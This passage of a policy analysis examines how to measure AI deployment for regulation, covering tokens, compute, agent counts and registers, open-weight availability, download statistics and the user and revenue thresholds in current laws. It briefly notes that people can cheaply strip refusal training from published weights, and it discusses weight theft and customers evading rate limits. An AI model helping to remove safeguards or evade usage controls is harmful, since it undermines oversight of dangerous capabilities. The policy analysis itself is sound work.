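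OpenAI employs Steinberger and paid the bill, so this is an extreme case. But heavy use by a few people also occurs on ordinary accounts. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, an OpenAI study by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), found that fewer than 1% of active users on personal plans had used Codex in the four weeks to mid-June 2026, yet Codex produced 16.5% of that group's output tokens across Codex and ChatGPT. The average Codex user therefore got about 20 times as much text from Codex as the average user got from ChatGPT. On business plans, 17.3% of users used Codex, and it produced 63.3% of output tokens. The Next Web points out that every number in the study comes from OpenAI, which has a financial interest in promoting Codex, though the low share of personal users does little to promote it.

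User counts also leave out most use of a model by software that runs unattended, such as the banks' fraud checks described earlier.

### Ten million people and a million agents

Suppose ten million people each send a chat service 20 requests a month, and each request uses 1,000 tokens. The total is 200 billion tokens a month. Another service has 2,000 firms as customers, and each firm runs 500 agents that continuously write 50 tokens a second. In a 30-day month, these million agents write about 130 trillion tokens, roughly 650 times the chat service's total.

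| In a 30-day month | Chat service | Agent service |
| --- | --- | --- |
| customers | 10 million people | 2,000 firms |
| requests, at 1,000 tokens each | 200 million | 130 billion |
| tokens | 200 billion | 130 trillion |
| operations, if the model has 100 billion parameters | 4 × 10^22 | 2.6 × 10^25 |
| copies at work at once, on average | about 1,500 | 1 million |

The operations row uses the rule of thumb that a model performs about two operations per parameter for each token. For the last row, a chat request takes 20 seconds at 50 tokens a second, so about 1,500 requests are in progress at any moment. The chat service has 5,000 times as many customers as the agent service, but the agent service is far larger by every other measure in the table.

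The assumed speed is modest. 金融界's *国内Token日均消耗量2026年6月约500万亿，为2025年12月近4倍* (2026), a summary of a Chinese monitoring report, gives average output speeds of 78 tokens a second for Chinese models in August 2026 and 113 for typical foreign ones. The assumption that the agents run without pause is less realistic. Even at OpenAI, the median employee had Codex running for only 2.5 hours on the day Johnston and colleagues examined. If each of the million agents ran for 2.5 hours a day, they would still produce 67 times as many tokens as the chat service uses. The chat service would use more tokens only if the agents were idle more than 99.8% of the time.

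### Requests and tokens

A request is one call to a model, which returns one response. Whoever runs the model can count requests and tokens, whether that is the developer, a cloud company or a customer with its own copy. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon all count the tokens in each API request because they charge by the token. An auditor could compare a provider's reported total with its invoices and with its customers' own records. A free chat service has no invoices, so the auditor would have to rely on its server logs.

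Requests are the weaker measure because they vary widely in size. Steinberger's requests averaged about 79,000 tokens. The invented chat service sends 26 times as many requests as Steinberger's team did but uses only a third as many tokens. A single instruction to an agent can also set off many calls (TechNode, 2026), and a developer could lower its count by bundling several calls into one.

Token totals include both what a model reads and what it writes. Steinberger's 100 agents each processed about 2,300 tokens a second, about 20 times as fast as typical models write, so most of those tokens must have been input, probably including the same files read many times. A rule would have to specify whether repeated input counts, and published figures are hard to compare without one. Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026) quotes Altman as saying in June that OpenAI's heaviest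 user used about 100 billion tokens a month, a sixth of the total on Steinberger's bill. The two figures may cover different periods, or Altman may have left out repeated input.

Reasoning can also inflate token counts. If an update makes a model think for ten times as long before it gives the same answer, its output tokens may rise almost tenfold even though nobody uses it more. The Decoder similarly argued that Google's token totals reflected computing effort more than real usage. Providers can largely correct for this because they already count reasoning tokens separately.

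Companies and governments have disclosed the following totals.

| | Date | Tokens | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | October 2025 | 7 billion a minute through its API | 650 million monthly app users |
| Google | October 2026 | 32 billion a minute through its API | 1 billion app users |
| OpenAI | October 2025 | 6 billion a minute through its API | 800 million weekly ChatGPT users |
| China, all services | June 2026 | 500 trillion a day | over 700 million users |

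Google published its 2025 figures with its quarterly results, and ETV Bharat's *ಸುಂದರ್ ಪಿಚೈ ಹೊಸ ದಾಖಲೆ* (2026) reports those from a year later. Tokens grew about 4.6-fold while app users rose by about half, but the two columns cover different products, because API tokens come from customers' software. OpenAI's figures, from PYMNTS's *OpenAI Bests Google in Race for Consumer AI Token Consumption*, have the same limitation. Totals also depend on which products they include. In 2025 Google announced 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month across all its products, more than four times what passed through its API.

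China's government already treats tokens as an economic statistic. According to Zhu's *China's Daily Token Usage Jumps 40% in Three Months*, the head of the National Data Administration said in March 2026 that tokens can be measured, priced and traded. The June total in Global Times' *China's token prices double, usage triples amid AI application boom* (2026) and the number of users in its *China's daily AI token use surges to 140 trillion* (2026) together give about 700,000 tokens per user per day, far more than anyone could read. Most of these tokens must therefore be text passed between pieces of software or input that a model processes repeatedly.

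Counts for individual models are also available, at least from resellers such as OpenRouter, which publishes weekly totals. Global Times' *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 processed 5 trillion tokens on OpenRouter from 5 to 11 October 2026, about twice as many as the week before. A weekly threshold could switch duties on and off when use changes this much, so a rule would need an average over several months. It would also have to avoid counting the same tokens at both the reseller and the developer.

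### Computing spent on running a model

Running compute is the number of arithmetic operations that chips perform in a given period to run a trained model. Unlike a count of requests, it rises when a model reasons for longer or handles longer inputs. The provider can calculate it from the number of tokens and the model's size, but for most closed models only the developer knows that size.

Outsiders can estimate a company's total computing from its electricity supply. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* does this for OpenAI, which disclosed that it used 0.2 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2023 and 0.6 gigawatts a year later. It converts such figures into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips. The result is an upper limit on the computing used to run models, because the same capacity also serves training and experiments. It also doesn't show how much computing went to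 any one model.

Chips could one day record how they are used. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes an early-stage design, FlexHEG, that would let an operator prove that its chips had not performed certain operations. The paper also warns that the distinction between training and running a model may become unreliable. In reinforcement learning, for example, developers run a model to produce the data they then train it on.

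Efficiency also distorts the measure. The investor Tunguz calculated from Google's results for the last quarter of 2025 that the company was getting 4.5 times as many tokens from each chip-hour. Its token output could therefore have grown 4.5-fold without moving it closer to a threshold set in chip-hours. Counting operations corrects for faster chips but not for smaller models. If the agent service in the table moved to a model with 2 billion parameters, its operations would fall by a factor of 50, from about 650 times the chat service's to about 13 times, though its agents might be doing the same work.

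Running compute is still worth watching because it can add to what a model can do. Ansari gives the example of a capability that takes 10^26 training operations if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it can make many attempts or reason at length. In the table, the agent service uses more operations in a month than the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25, which covers only training operations.

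### Counting agents

The number of agents running at the same time is the closest measure to a count of workers, but it isn't obvious where one agent ends and another begins. An agent can hand parts of its task to copies of itself, or wait an hour for a reply. Johnston and colleagues count two Codex agents as simultaneous if they work in different conversation threads and overlap for at least 30 seconds. By this definition, about two thirds of Codex users outside OpenAI never ran more than one agent at a time during a week in June 2026, while 28.6% of users at OpenAI ran five or more at once at some point that week.

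A peak count of running agents can mislead, because someone who runs five agents for one minute gets the same count as someone who runs five all month. Adding up the hours agents work avoids this problem. The most active 1% of OpenAI's Codex users each ran agents for a total of about 71 hours or more a day, which is possible because several agents worked at once. This measure still leaves out agents run from automated scripts, which people are least likely to be watching.

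OpenAI can see threads in its own product. A provider that sells only API access sees a stream of requests, and the customer's software determines which belong to one agent. Customers may not know this either. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026) cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 68% of organisations could not clearly distinguish what their people did from what their agents did.

Registration could fill some of this gap. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that a guide from China's internet regulator calls for a central platform where anyone checking an agent could look up its developer, capabilities and compliance certificates. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) discusses academic proposals for identifying agents. Kolt considers the idea of identifiers similar to business registrations. Werbach would give every agent a basic identifier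 and offer legal protection to those who register its function, responsible deployer and degree of autonomy. The EU's register of AI systems probably misses most agents because it covers only uses the AI Act lists as high-risk.

These proposals are mainly meant to establish who is responsible for an agent. Counting running copies would also require an identifier for each one, since a single registered product might have a million of them. *SAGA* (2025), a technical design, partly meets this need by tying each agent to a user and a device and checking that its identifier is unique.

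Without such ties, a register is easy to inflate. Moltbook, a social network for agents, claimed 1.5 million registered agents in early 2026. The security company Wiz found only 17,000 human owners in Moltbook's database, and reports in *Hacking Moltbook* that anyone could have registered millions of agents with a simple loop. People could also post while pretending to be agents. If registration brought burdensome duties, owners would probably run many agents under one registration, and the register would undercount them.

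### Which controls at the point of use are feasible

Ansari's September 2026 taxonomy covers controls that act when someone uses a model rather than when a developer trains it. It rates 20 of them by how close they are to practical use.

| Rating | Number | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| deployable now | 15 | token counts, customer identification, rate limits, cutting off access |
| two to three years away | 2 | proof from secure hardware of which model ran |
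| five to ten years away | 2 | mathematical proof that a given model produced a given output |
| speculative | 1 | energy use per request |

"Deployable" means only that a major provider already sells or uses the underlying technology. Ansari assigned the ratings alone. A second rater checked seven and agreed on five. Still, the result is encouraging for a rule based on tokens, because the basic records exist.

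Rate limits can restrict the amount of use as well as measure it. Anthropic's published limits range from 50 requests a minute for the lowest tier of customers to 4,000 for the highest numbered tier. A regulator could require a lower limit until a model had passed further tests, and the provider would need no new equipment. A customer might avoid the limit by spreading its agents over many accounts, so the limit would have to apply to the customer rather than the account.

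How well these measures work depends on who is trying to evade the rule. Ansari found 13 of the 20 controls adequate against users with few resources, but none adequate against a state that runs models on its own infrastructure. Token counts fail in that case because the state keeps the records. The same problem arises on a smaller scale when someone runs downloaded weights on a private machine.

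### Privacy, trade secrets and harm

Ansari compares monitoring the content of individual requests to surveillance of communications, and considers it unsettled whether privacy law would allow enough monitoring for effective enforcement. A monthly total per model is much less intrusive, because it contains no messages and the provider already has the numbers for billing. Johnston and colleagues classified what people used Codex for without any researcher reading their messages, though software still had to process them. Agent registers are harder to defend on privacy grounds, since their purpose is to connect an agent's actions to a person.

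Companies also have commercial reasons to keep these numbers private. A competitor could estimate revenue from total tokens and listed prices, or a model's size from total tokens and the computing used to run it. The Codex study shows growth relative to a starting date but omits absolute totals. Companies do publish totals that make them look successful. A regulator could receive the rest in confidence and announce only that a model had passed a threshold.

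The objection that the amount of use has little to do with harm is harder to answer. An analyst quoted by Global Times notes that making a short drama with AI can take far more tokens than drafting an article. A usage threshold would burden harmless video services and, like a user threshold, would do nothing about a single dangerous answer.

The amount of use matters for mistakes that accumulate. If an agent makes a damaging error once in every 100,000 hours of work, a million agents working continuously will make ten an hour. A regulator concerned about these errors could count actions instead of tokens. Johnston and colleagues found that 60.3% of exchanges with Codex and 21.9% of those with ChatGPT used at least one external tool, so OpenAI already has much of the necessary data. The count would have to separate tools that only look something up from those that change something, so that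 a web search doesn't count as much as a bank transfer.

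## Open weights: availability that cannot be counted or withdrawn

Whoever runs a model can count its users and tokens and, with more difficulty, its agents. Once a developer publishes the weights, thousands of others can each run a copy, and most of them don't report their usage to anyone.

### What happens after publication

A developer usually publishes weights by uploading files to a site such as Hugging Face. People download the files, run the model on their own or rented machines, and pass copies on. The US telecommunications agency NTIA's report *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) points out that the developer can then neither withdraw access nor see what users do. Deleting the upload stops new downloads from that page, but existing copies still work. The French company Mistral AI released its model Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a system in which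 users send files directly to each other, so removing the files from any one site would not stop them from spreading.

Users can also change the model by training it further on their own data, compressing it to fit a smaller machine or merging it with another model, all of which cost much less than training one from scratch. MIRI (2024), a research institute concerned with the risk of humans losing control of AI, adds that users can cheaply remove the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Outsiders may never learn of such a change unless the user uploads the result. The same lack of oversight benefits hospitals, which can use the model without sending patients' records to another company.

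### The NTIA inquiry

The main official attempt to define "widely available" weights began with *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" in detail, as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that could pose a serious risk to security. It required the Commerce Department to consult the public on such models with "widely available" weights, and NTIA ran the consultation.

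NTIA's notice in the Federal Register (2024) acknowledged that "wide availability" had no clear or agreed definition. It asked whether "level of distribution" should define the term and, if so, at what level weights should be "presumed" widely available. It gave "10,000 entities; 1 million entities; open publication" as examples but didn't propose either number as a threshold. The numbers referred to entities rather than people or downloads, and the notice didn't explain whether a company with 50,000 employees counted as one entity.

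Stability AI's *Comments on Dual Use Foundation AI Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), one of 332 comments NTIA received, opposed any single distribution threshold. The company, which develops image generators and publishes their weights, argued that the number of recipients may have little to do with the risk, that weights may spread further than the developer intended, and that nobody can reliably monitor the spread. Stability AI had a commercial interest in avoiding restrictions, but the last two points are hard to dispute.

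Castro (2024), of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, also rejected counting downloads or hosts. He proposed a test of whether anyone can get the weights freely on the internet, modelled on a US tax rule about documents that charities must disclose. Under that rule, a document is widely available if the organisation tells people how to download it and they can make an exact copy without paying or needing special equipment. When developers make people request access first, Castro would still call the weights widely available if approval is automatic, but not if the developer chooses among the applicants.

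Hugging Face (2024) wanted the term to reflect the scale of access and also its breadth, meaning access for different kinds of people, especially independent researchers who could find a model's faults. It also pointed out that many people who can download a model lack the computers or skills to run it, so an API may give far more people practical access than published weights do.

NTIA set no number in its July 2024 report. The report's glossary covers models whose weights the developer has "released openly to the public", by download or other means. This definition is closest to the notice's third example, open publication. NTIA recommended against restricting such releases "at this time", but wanted the government to monitor the risks and be ready to act.

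It wanted the government to monitor, among other things, how long open models take to match closed ones, which depends on when a model counts as released. MIRI estimated a lag of about two years for OpenAI's GPT-3.5, from March 2022 to the release of Mixtral in December 2023. Stability AI said Meta's Llama 2 took about eight months to rival GPT-3.5, which is right only if the count starts around the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Counting from March 2022, Llama 2 took 16 months.

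### What current law does

NTIA's definition has no legal force. Under California's act, publishing a frontier model's weights counts as deployment even if nobody downloads them. But publication is not a new deployment under the act if the developer has already sold access to the model through an API. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would treat publication as a new event because it lists the release of weights as an example of a substantial modification.

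The EU AI Act also sets no threshold for the number of copies. Recital 97 lists direct download among the ways of placing a model on the market. The Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from some documentation duties, unless the models pose systemic risk. The exemption depends partly on the licence, which is a poor indicator of how widely the weights have spread. A licence that bans certain uses may disqualify a model from the exemption without preventing anyone from downloading it.

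The Act presumes that a model has high impact once it has 10,000 registered business users, a test that fits open weights badly. Every business in Europe can download a published model, but if the site requires no registration, the provider may have no registered users.

### Four possible definitions

A rule could call weights widely available when anyone can get them, when downloads reach a set number, when several cloud companies host the model, or when enough products contain it. The table below applies these tests to four cases, using invented thresholds.

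| | Anyone can get the weights | 10,000 downloads | Three cloud hosts | Built into 100 products |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| published model with 70 downloads | yes | no | no | no |
| weights licensed to 200 firms | no | no | possibly | yes, if half the firms build one product each |
| stolen weights that a thief shares by BitTorrent | yes | unknown | unlikely | unknown |
| Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 | no | no | yes | no |

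Cloud hosts are easy to count because they advertise what they offer. The US civil liberties group CDT (2024) reported that Microsoft, Amazon and Google all offered open models. But all three also hosted Mythos Preview, whose weights Anthropic kept private. Counting only hosts of published weights would mostly identify models that the first test had already covered.

Counting the products that use a model comes closer to measuring how much depends on it. CDT names Dell and Wells Fargo among companies starting to use open models internally, and cites Meta's claim that tens of thousands of startups were using Llama 2 by September 2023. But a developer of open weights can't list these products, because nobody has to tell it about them. In its notice, NTIA asked whether companies should disclose that they use open models. If they also had to name the model, a regulator could compile a list, but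 the list would still omit people who run models privately, whom Röttger and colleagues also do not cover.

The first test is the easiest to enforce because a regulator can check whether a stranger can download the weights, and the developer knows the answer before uploading them. The test doesn't show whether anyone uses the model, so it can't replace a count of users where the concern is political slant or another harm from wide use.

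### What a download figure measures

Hosting sites publish download counts, which seem the obvious measure. A model may consist of many files, so counting every file would record one download as several. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the site instead counts requests for selected "query files".

According to an unofficial answer on its forum, *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing zero?*, the default query file is a small configuration file, and every request for it counts as a download, even one that only checks the file without fetching it. Someone who downloads only the weights may not be counted.

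The figure can therefore be far higher than the number of users, or far lower when one download serves a whole app. If a company's testing system starts 1,000 new machines a day and each one downloads the model, that company alone would add 10,000 downloads in ten days. In *Why do we call "download counts" a noisy variable?*, the Hugging Face user yjernite lists further sources of error, including saved copies that machines reuse, changing internet addresses and the removal of spam downloads. Copies that people share through BitTorrent or on a USB stick don't appear in the site's figures.

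In December 2023, Meta reported that its Llama models had more than 100 million downloads, according to CDT. This figure shows strong interest but can't be converted into a number of people. A legal threshold based on downloads would also distort the count. A developer could stay below the threshold by distributing the weights through BitTorrent, and a competitor could push the developer over it by writing a program that downloads the model repeatedly.

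### Licensed, stolen and modified weights

Suppose a developer licenses its weights to 200 firms and forbids them to share the files. The developer has deployed the model under California's definition, but the weights are not widely available under NTIA's. NTIA's definition seems right here as long as the firms keep the weights secure, but that depends on the security of all 200. If each firm has an independent 1% chance of leaking the weights in a year, the chance of at least one leak is 87%. If each firm's chance is 0.1%, it is 18%.

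Meta meant the weights of its first LLaMA model for researchers, but they leaked in 2023. MIRI counts this, and a later leak that Mistral reported, as cases of weights becoming widely available without the developer's consent. It also warns that putting weights on consumer devices gives attackers more places to steal them from. A model might be installed on 100 million phones whose owners can't normally extract its weights, but one person who breaks that protection could publish them.

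If a thief posts a model's weights online, the public has the model even though the developer has not released it, so a definition based on what the developer does gives a different answer from one based on who can get the weights. The first kind of definition would make sense for duties before release, and the second for deciding whether the public is exposed. A theft can also be dangerous even if the weights do not become widely available. Stability AI acknowledges that where the concern is, for example, biological weapons, a single theft could be an unacceptable risk, and that rules might then focus on how securely developers store weights, including those of closed models. California's act makes the theft of frontier model weights a reportable incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer might not have to report a theft while there was still time to prevent harm.

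Modified copies complicate any count. Stability AI found that Hugging Face hosted 78,493 modified versions of models from 18 popular families by February 2024. Suppose people download an original model 8,000 times and a modified version two million times. If a rule with a threshold of one million downloads counts them separately, it covers only the modified version, whose maker may be a student with no means of testing it. If the rule adds them together, the original developer becomes responsible for a copy that it can't change and may not know about. When someone merges two models, regulators must also decide which original the merged model's downloads count toward.

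The EU's rule for modified models would often leave the student without new duties, because removing a model's safeguards takes far less than a third of the original training compute. Assessing a copy by what the modification does would be better, but a regulator can assess only the copies it finds. Regulators can avoid much of this difficulty by treating publication of the original as the decisive event, because the developer can consider likely modifications while it still controls the weights.

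### Should publication count as broad deployment at once?

The best argument for counting the publication of a model's weights as broad deployment is that it can't be undone. Suppose a law requires a safety test once a model reaches 10,000 users, and the model fails. A developer that offers the model only through an API can switch it off. A developer that has published the weights can delete its upload, but thousands of people will still have the model and can make more copies. For the result to make much difference, the test has to come before the first download.

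MIRI adds that a model may become more capable after release, as people find better ways to prompt it, connect it to tools or train it further. The developer can then restrict an API, but not weights that others already hold. NTIA accepted that release is practically irreversible and warned that evidence of danger might appear only afterwards. It still recommended no restrictions because it found the evidence insufficient either way. NTIA made that recommendation 21 months before Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview over its hacking abilities, so it is weak evidence on whether publishing a model of that class would be safe.

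One reply is that most published models are little used, and Stability AI's figures give this some support. As of early 2024, the 12,132 modified versions of Llama had averaged about 960 downloads each, and the 258 versions of the company's own StableLM had averaged about 70. A few popular versions probably account for much of the total. Calling them all broadly deployed would be misleading if the term is meant to describe actual use, and imposing heavy duties on all their makers would be absurd. But if a model has dangerous capabilities, even one download may be too many. A rule could count publication as broad deployment only for models above a capability or compute threshold, which would exclude most hobby projects.

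Supporters of open weights also point out that outside researchers can examine a model directly, small companies can build on it without paying for training, and users don't depend on a supplier that may change the model or its price. MIRI itself considers the research benefits important, and in 2024 it saw them as a reason to make the models of that time more open. These benefits are good reasons to keep the duties on publication light, but they don't make a published model less available. A law could classify publication as broad deployment and require only a short report for most models. Stability AI's concern about driving away small developers would apply mainly if the classification brought expensive testing or a ban.

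NTIA's concept of marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what already exists, raises a harder objection. If five equally capable models are already public, keeping a sixth private achieves little, even though its release would also be irreversible. This suggests being strictest with the first open model to reach a dangerous level of capability. A regulator would have to compare each new model with those already public, including modified versions that may be more capable than the originals.

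Irreversibility is also partly a matter of degree. NTIA notes that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, where legal demands to remove them have a better chance of working. Hugging Face adds that a company may be reluctant to withdraw even a closed model once it is part of a popular product. But a court can order that company to switch the model off, while no court can identify everyone who holds a copy of published weights.

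## Thresholds: choosing the number and what to combine it with

After lawmakers decide what to count, they have to pick a number and decide what happens when a company reaches it. Passing a million users, for example, could impose a duty immediately, create a presumption that the company can dispute, or only give a regulator a reason to look more closely.

### From a number to a duty

Under a fixed threshold, duties start when a company reaches the number, without an official having to rule on the case. For example, a foreign AI company that averages a million daily users in South Korea must appoint a representative there. Under a rebuttable presumption, duties also start at the number, but the company can try to show that it is an exception. The EU AI Act takes this approach to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, whose providers may argue that a model lacks high-impact capabilities.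 With designation, duties start only after a regulator's decision, which often weighs several factors. The EU's Digital Services Act combines a numerical threshold with designation, so a platform with 45 million users has no extra duties until the Commission designates it.

| | Fixed threshold | Rebuttable presumption | Designation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can a company predict its duties? | yes, if the counting rule is clear | mostly | only roughly |
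| When do they start? | at the number | at the number, unless the company wins its argument | after a decision, which took ten months for ChatGPT |
| How can it avoid them? | by staying just below | by staying just below, or by arguing | by persuading the regulator or dragging out the case |

In *Beyond FLOPs*, Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn argue for clear criteria because they think a multi-part qualitative test would create too much uncertainty and discourage innovation. They work for a law firm that advises companies, but their concern is reasonable when a company has to apply a vague test to itself. Regulators should worry about such tests too. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier AI rule in New York that let companies decide for themselves whether they were covered, which led to widespread "null compliance".

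Designation is less open to this objection because a company has no new duties until the regulator contacts it, so it can't break the rule by guessing wrong about the next year. A sensible mix would use a fixed number for duties that are easy to meet, such as reporting how many users a service has, and designation for more burdensome ones.

### The numbers in use

Most of the scale thresholds that governments have set or proposed for AI appear to have no published justification. The table gives their status in early December 2026.

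| Rule | Number | What it triggers | Reason for the number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California AI Transparency Act (threshold repealed in September 2026) | over 1 million monthly visitors or users | a detection tool and disclosures for AI-made media | none known |
| California's rule for large online platforms (from January 2027) | over 2 million unique monthly users | detecting and showing data about where content came from | none known |
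| South Korea's AI Basic Act (in force) | 1 million average daily users, or total revenue above 1 trillion won, or AI revenue above 10 billion won | a domestic representative for foreign companies | mostly copied from older laws |
| China's measures on human-like services (in force) | 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly active users | a safety assessment | none known |
| California's SB 53 (in force) | revenue above $500 million a year | a published safety framework and other extra duties for frontier developers | none known |
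| California's AB 1609 (from January 2027) | revenue above $500 million a year | customer-service chatbots may not pose as human, and customers can ask for a person | none known |
| FRONTIER Act, "large" tier (July text of a bill under revision) | revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending | a safety framework, a yearly audit and registration | none given |
| FRONTIER Act, "very large" tier (same text) | revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending | continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation | none given |

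California's million-user test was in effect for only about two months. From 2 August 2026, it applied to anyone who produced a generative AI system that was publicly accessible in the state and had "over 1,000,000 monthly visitors or users" (California Legislature, *Assembly Bill No. 853*, 2025). The wording doesn't require users to be Californians, so the natural reading counts them worldwide. It also counts people who open the page and leave. According to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*, each violation carried a $5,000 penalty, and each day counted as a new violation.

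On 30 September the governor signed SB 1000, which removed the threshold immediately, according to the National Law Review's *California Enacts AI Spokespeople, Chatbots and Content Disclosures Laws* (2026). The act now covers generative AI systems of any size that the public can use in California, with some exemptions. The California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026) gives two reasons for the change. People who downloaded and modified an open-source system could avoid the duties under the old test, and the bill's author argued that adding the disclosures costs little compared with developing a model.

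The second reason is weak for the people the first one concerns, because someone who modifies a downloaded model never paid to develop it. The bill eases their burden by letting a provider send users to a third party's verification tool instead of building one, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026) explains. The first reason seems decisive anyway. A fake image made with an obscure program is as deceptive as one made with a famous program and can spread just as far, so the program's number of users was a poor guide to the harm.

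A missing word leaves the scope of the same act's two-million-user test for platforms unclear. The test covers a platform that "exceeded 2,000,000 unique monthly users during the preceding 12 months", which could mean in every month, in at least one month or on average.

South Korea counts daily users, so its threshold of one million is much higher than California's one million. If the typical user of a service uses it on three days in a 30-day month, the service needs ten million monthly users to average a million a day. According to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), the average covers the last three months of the previous year. A service that reached five million daily users in July but fell to 900,000 by October and stayed there would not meet the threshold.

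Meeting either revenue test can also trigger the duty, as can a fine for ignoring a suspension or corrective order, according to the International Trade Administration, a US government agency. Mondaq's *A Closer Look at Korea's Foundational AI Act* notes that the total-revenue and user thresholds resemble those in South Korea's data protection law, while the AI-revenue test is new. The Asia Business Daily traces the revenue standards to the country's law on communications networks. Matching older laws saves companies some work, but it doesn't show that a million users is the right threshold for AI.

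IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* criticizes the thresholds for sparing all but the largest technology companies. That criticism fits the total-revenue threshold of about $660 million, but a company selling about $7 million of AI services would meet the AI-revenue threshold. It is fairer to call the penalty weak. The maximum fine for failing to appoint a representative is 30 million won, or 0.003% of the total-revenue threshold.

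China's threshold applies to a much narrower group of services. The measures cover AI, such as virtual companions, that imitates a human personality and offers continuing emotional interaction, but exclude ordinary customer service and work assistants, according to the Chinese law firm Han Kun (2026). They take effect on 15 July 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic Interactive Artificial Intelligence Services*). A provider must assess safety and report to the provincial internet regulator before launch, and again on reaching either user threshold, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Han Kun lists further triggers, including a major change caused by new technology and a possible risk to national security or the public interest.

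This is close to a rule on broad deployment. The first assessment happens before anyone can be harmed, and the second can use evidence from real users. A threshold of 100,000 is tiny for a country of China's size, but it makes sense if the concern is emotional dependence, which can seriously harm even a single person. The registered-user test differs from the active-user test because registrations accumulate, so a service that people try and abandon may pass a million registrations with few people still using it.

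### Sizing the company

The FRONTIER Act sorts developers into tiers by their revenue and AI spending over the preceding 36 months, including affiliates, rather than by deployment. The tiers apply only to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. All of these developers must publish a deployment report, and each higher tier adds further duties.

Company size is a better indicator of who can afford an audit than of who is dangerous. A laboratory that spent $5 billion on a frontier model and sold nothing would stay out of the "large" tier because it would lack the $50 million in revenue. It would then be exempt from the duties on internal use that apply to that tier and above, although those duties are most clearly needed for a laboratory without customers.

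Bommasani and colleagues compare company size with three other bases for a threshold. They ask when someone can first measure each quantity, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can check the measurement.

| Basis | Example | When it is known | Who can check it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| developer | employees or revenue | before a model exists | auditors, from the accounts |
| cost | training compute | roughly, before training | whoever operates the data centre |
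| model | score on a test of hacking ability | after training | outside testers with access |
| impact | number of commercial users | after deployment | often only the provider, and for open weights perhaps nobody |

Other fields use all four kinds of threshold. US workplace-safety rules partly exempt businesses with ten or fewer employees from keeping injury records. The Clean Air Act requires permits for some plants that could emit at least 100 tons of a pollutant a year. Children's products may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead, a limit that a laboratory can check before sale. The Digital Services Act's user threshold is an example of an impact threshold.

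For AI, Bommasani and colleagues advise against ordinary measures of company size. DeepSeek showed that a small developer can build an influential model. When their report appeared in 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI could look small by headcount, while a large manufacturer that was only experimenting with AI would look big. Bommasani and colleagues would use training compute, if at all, as an easy first filter. They find test results and observed impact more promising for safety rules, but doubt that enough trustworthy tests exist yet.

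California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act address part of this criticism by applying the compute filter first, so a car maker's revenue alone brings no duties. The FRONTIER Act also counts only AI-related spending. Neither solves the DeepSeek problem, because a small developer with a very capable model still gets the lighter duties, however many people use the model.

### Combining several measures

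Bommasani and colleagues conclude that no single measure is adequate, because rules have different aims and each measure fails in some cases. How a law combines its measures matters as much as which measures it uses. South Korea joins its measures with "or", so a company must stay below all three thresholds to avoid the duty. A chatbot with three million daily Korean users is covered even if it has no revenue. The FRONTIER Act joins revenue and spending with "and", so a developer can leave a tier by falling below either threshold.

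Joining criteria with "or" makes a rule harder to avoid than joining them with "and", but the rule then covers more companies that pose little risk. The EU AI Act instead lets the Commission weigh the criteria in Annex XIII together when designating models, which makes designation less predictable.

A law can also use its measures in sequence. It could use compute to select models to examine before release, then tests to find the dangerous ones, and later a user count to trigger a check for harms from wide use. No measure would be needed before it was available. A developer would know early that it might face the later steps, which partly answers the objection that nobody can count users before deployment.

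### Serious uses with few users

None of the numbers in the table of current rules depends on how badly a mistake could hurt someone, although China's rule applies to a kind of service that can hurt people. Suppose 300 hospitals use a model to decide which emergency patients a doctor sees first, and each hospital receives 200 such patients a day. The model ranks 60,000 people a day. If it wrongly delays urgent care in one of every 10,000 cases, it harms about six patients a day, or about 2,200 a year. Suppose also that three million hobbyists use another model to draw dragons, and can redo a picture when the model makes a mistake. A threshold of a million users would cover only the drawing model.

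Counting patients instead of hospital staff would put the first model over the threshold, but it wouldn't help with a system that allocates donor organs, which may affect only a few thousand people a year. In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) use organ allocation as an example of a system that can need intense scrutiny despite being built with little computing power. They propose judging a system on four factors: how severe the harm is, whether people can avoid or contest the system's use, how widely it operates, and which groups bear the harm. The second factor would count for more with an unconscious patient, who can't ask for a different queue, than with the hobbyists, who can close the program.

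They are writing about fairness, and they accept that compute may serve as a rough proxy for some catastrophic risks. Their argument is convincing for fairness, because even a very simple statistical model can discriminate severely when a bank uses it to grant credit. The argument also implies regulating systems rather than models, since a model that is harmless in one product may be decisive in another.

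The law can list serious uses and cover them at any size, or it can set a lower threshold for them. Both methods are cruder than weighting each user by seriousness, but they seem better. For the hospitals to equal the hobbyists, one hospital would have to count as 10,000 hobbyists, and it is hard to see how a legislator could defend that figure over 1,000 or 100,000.

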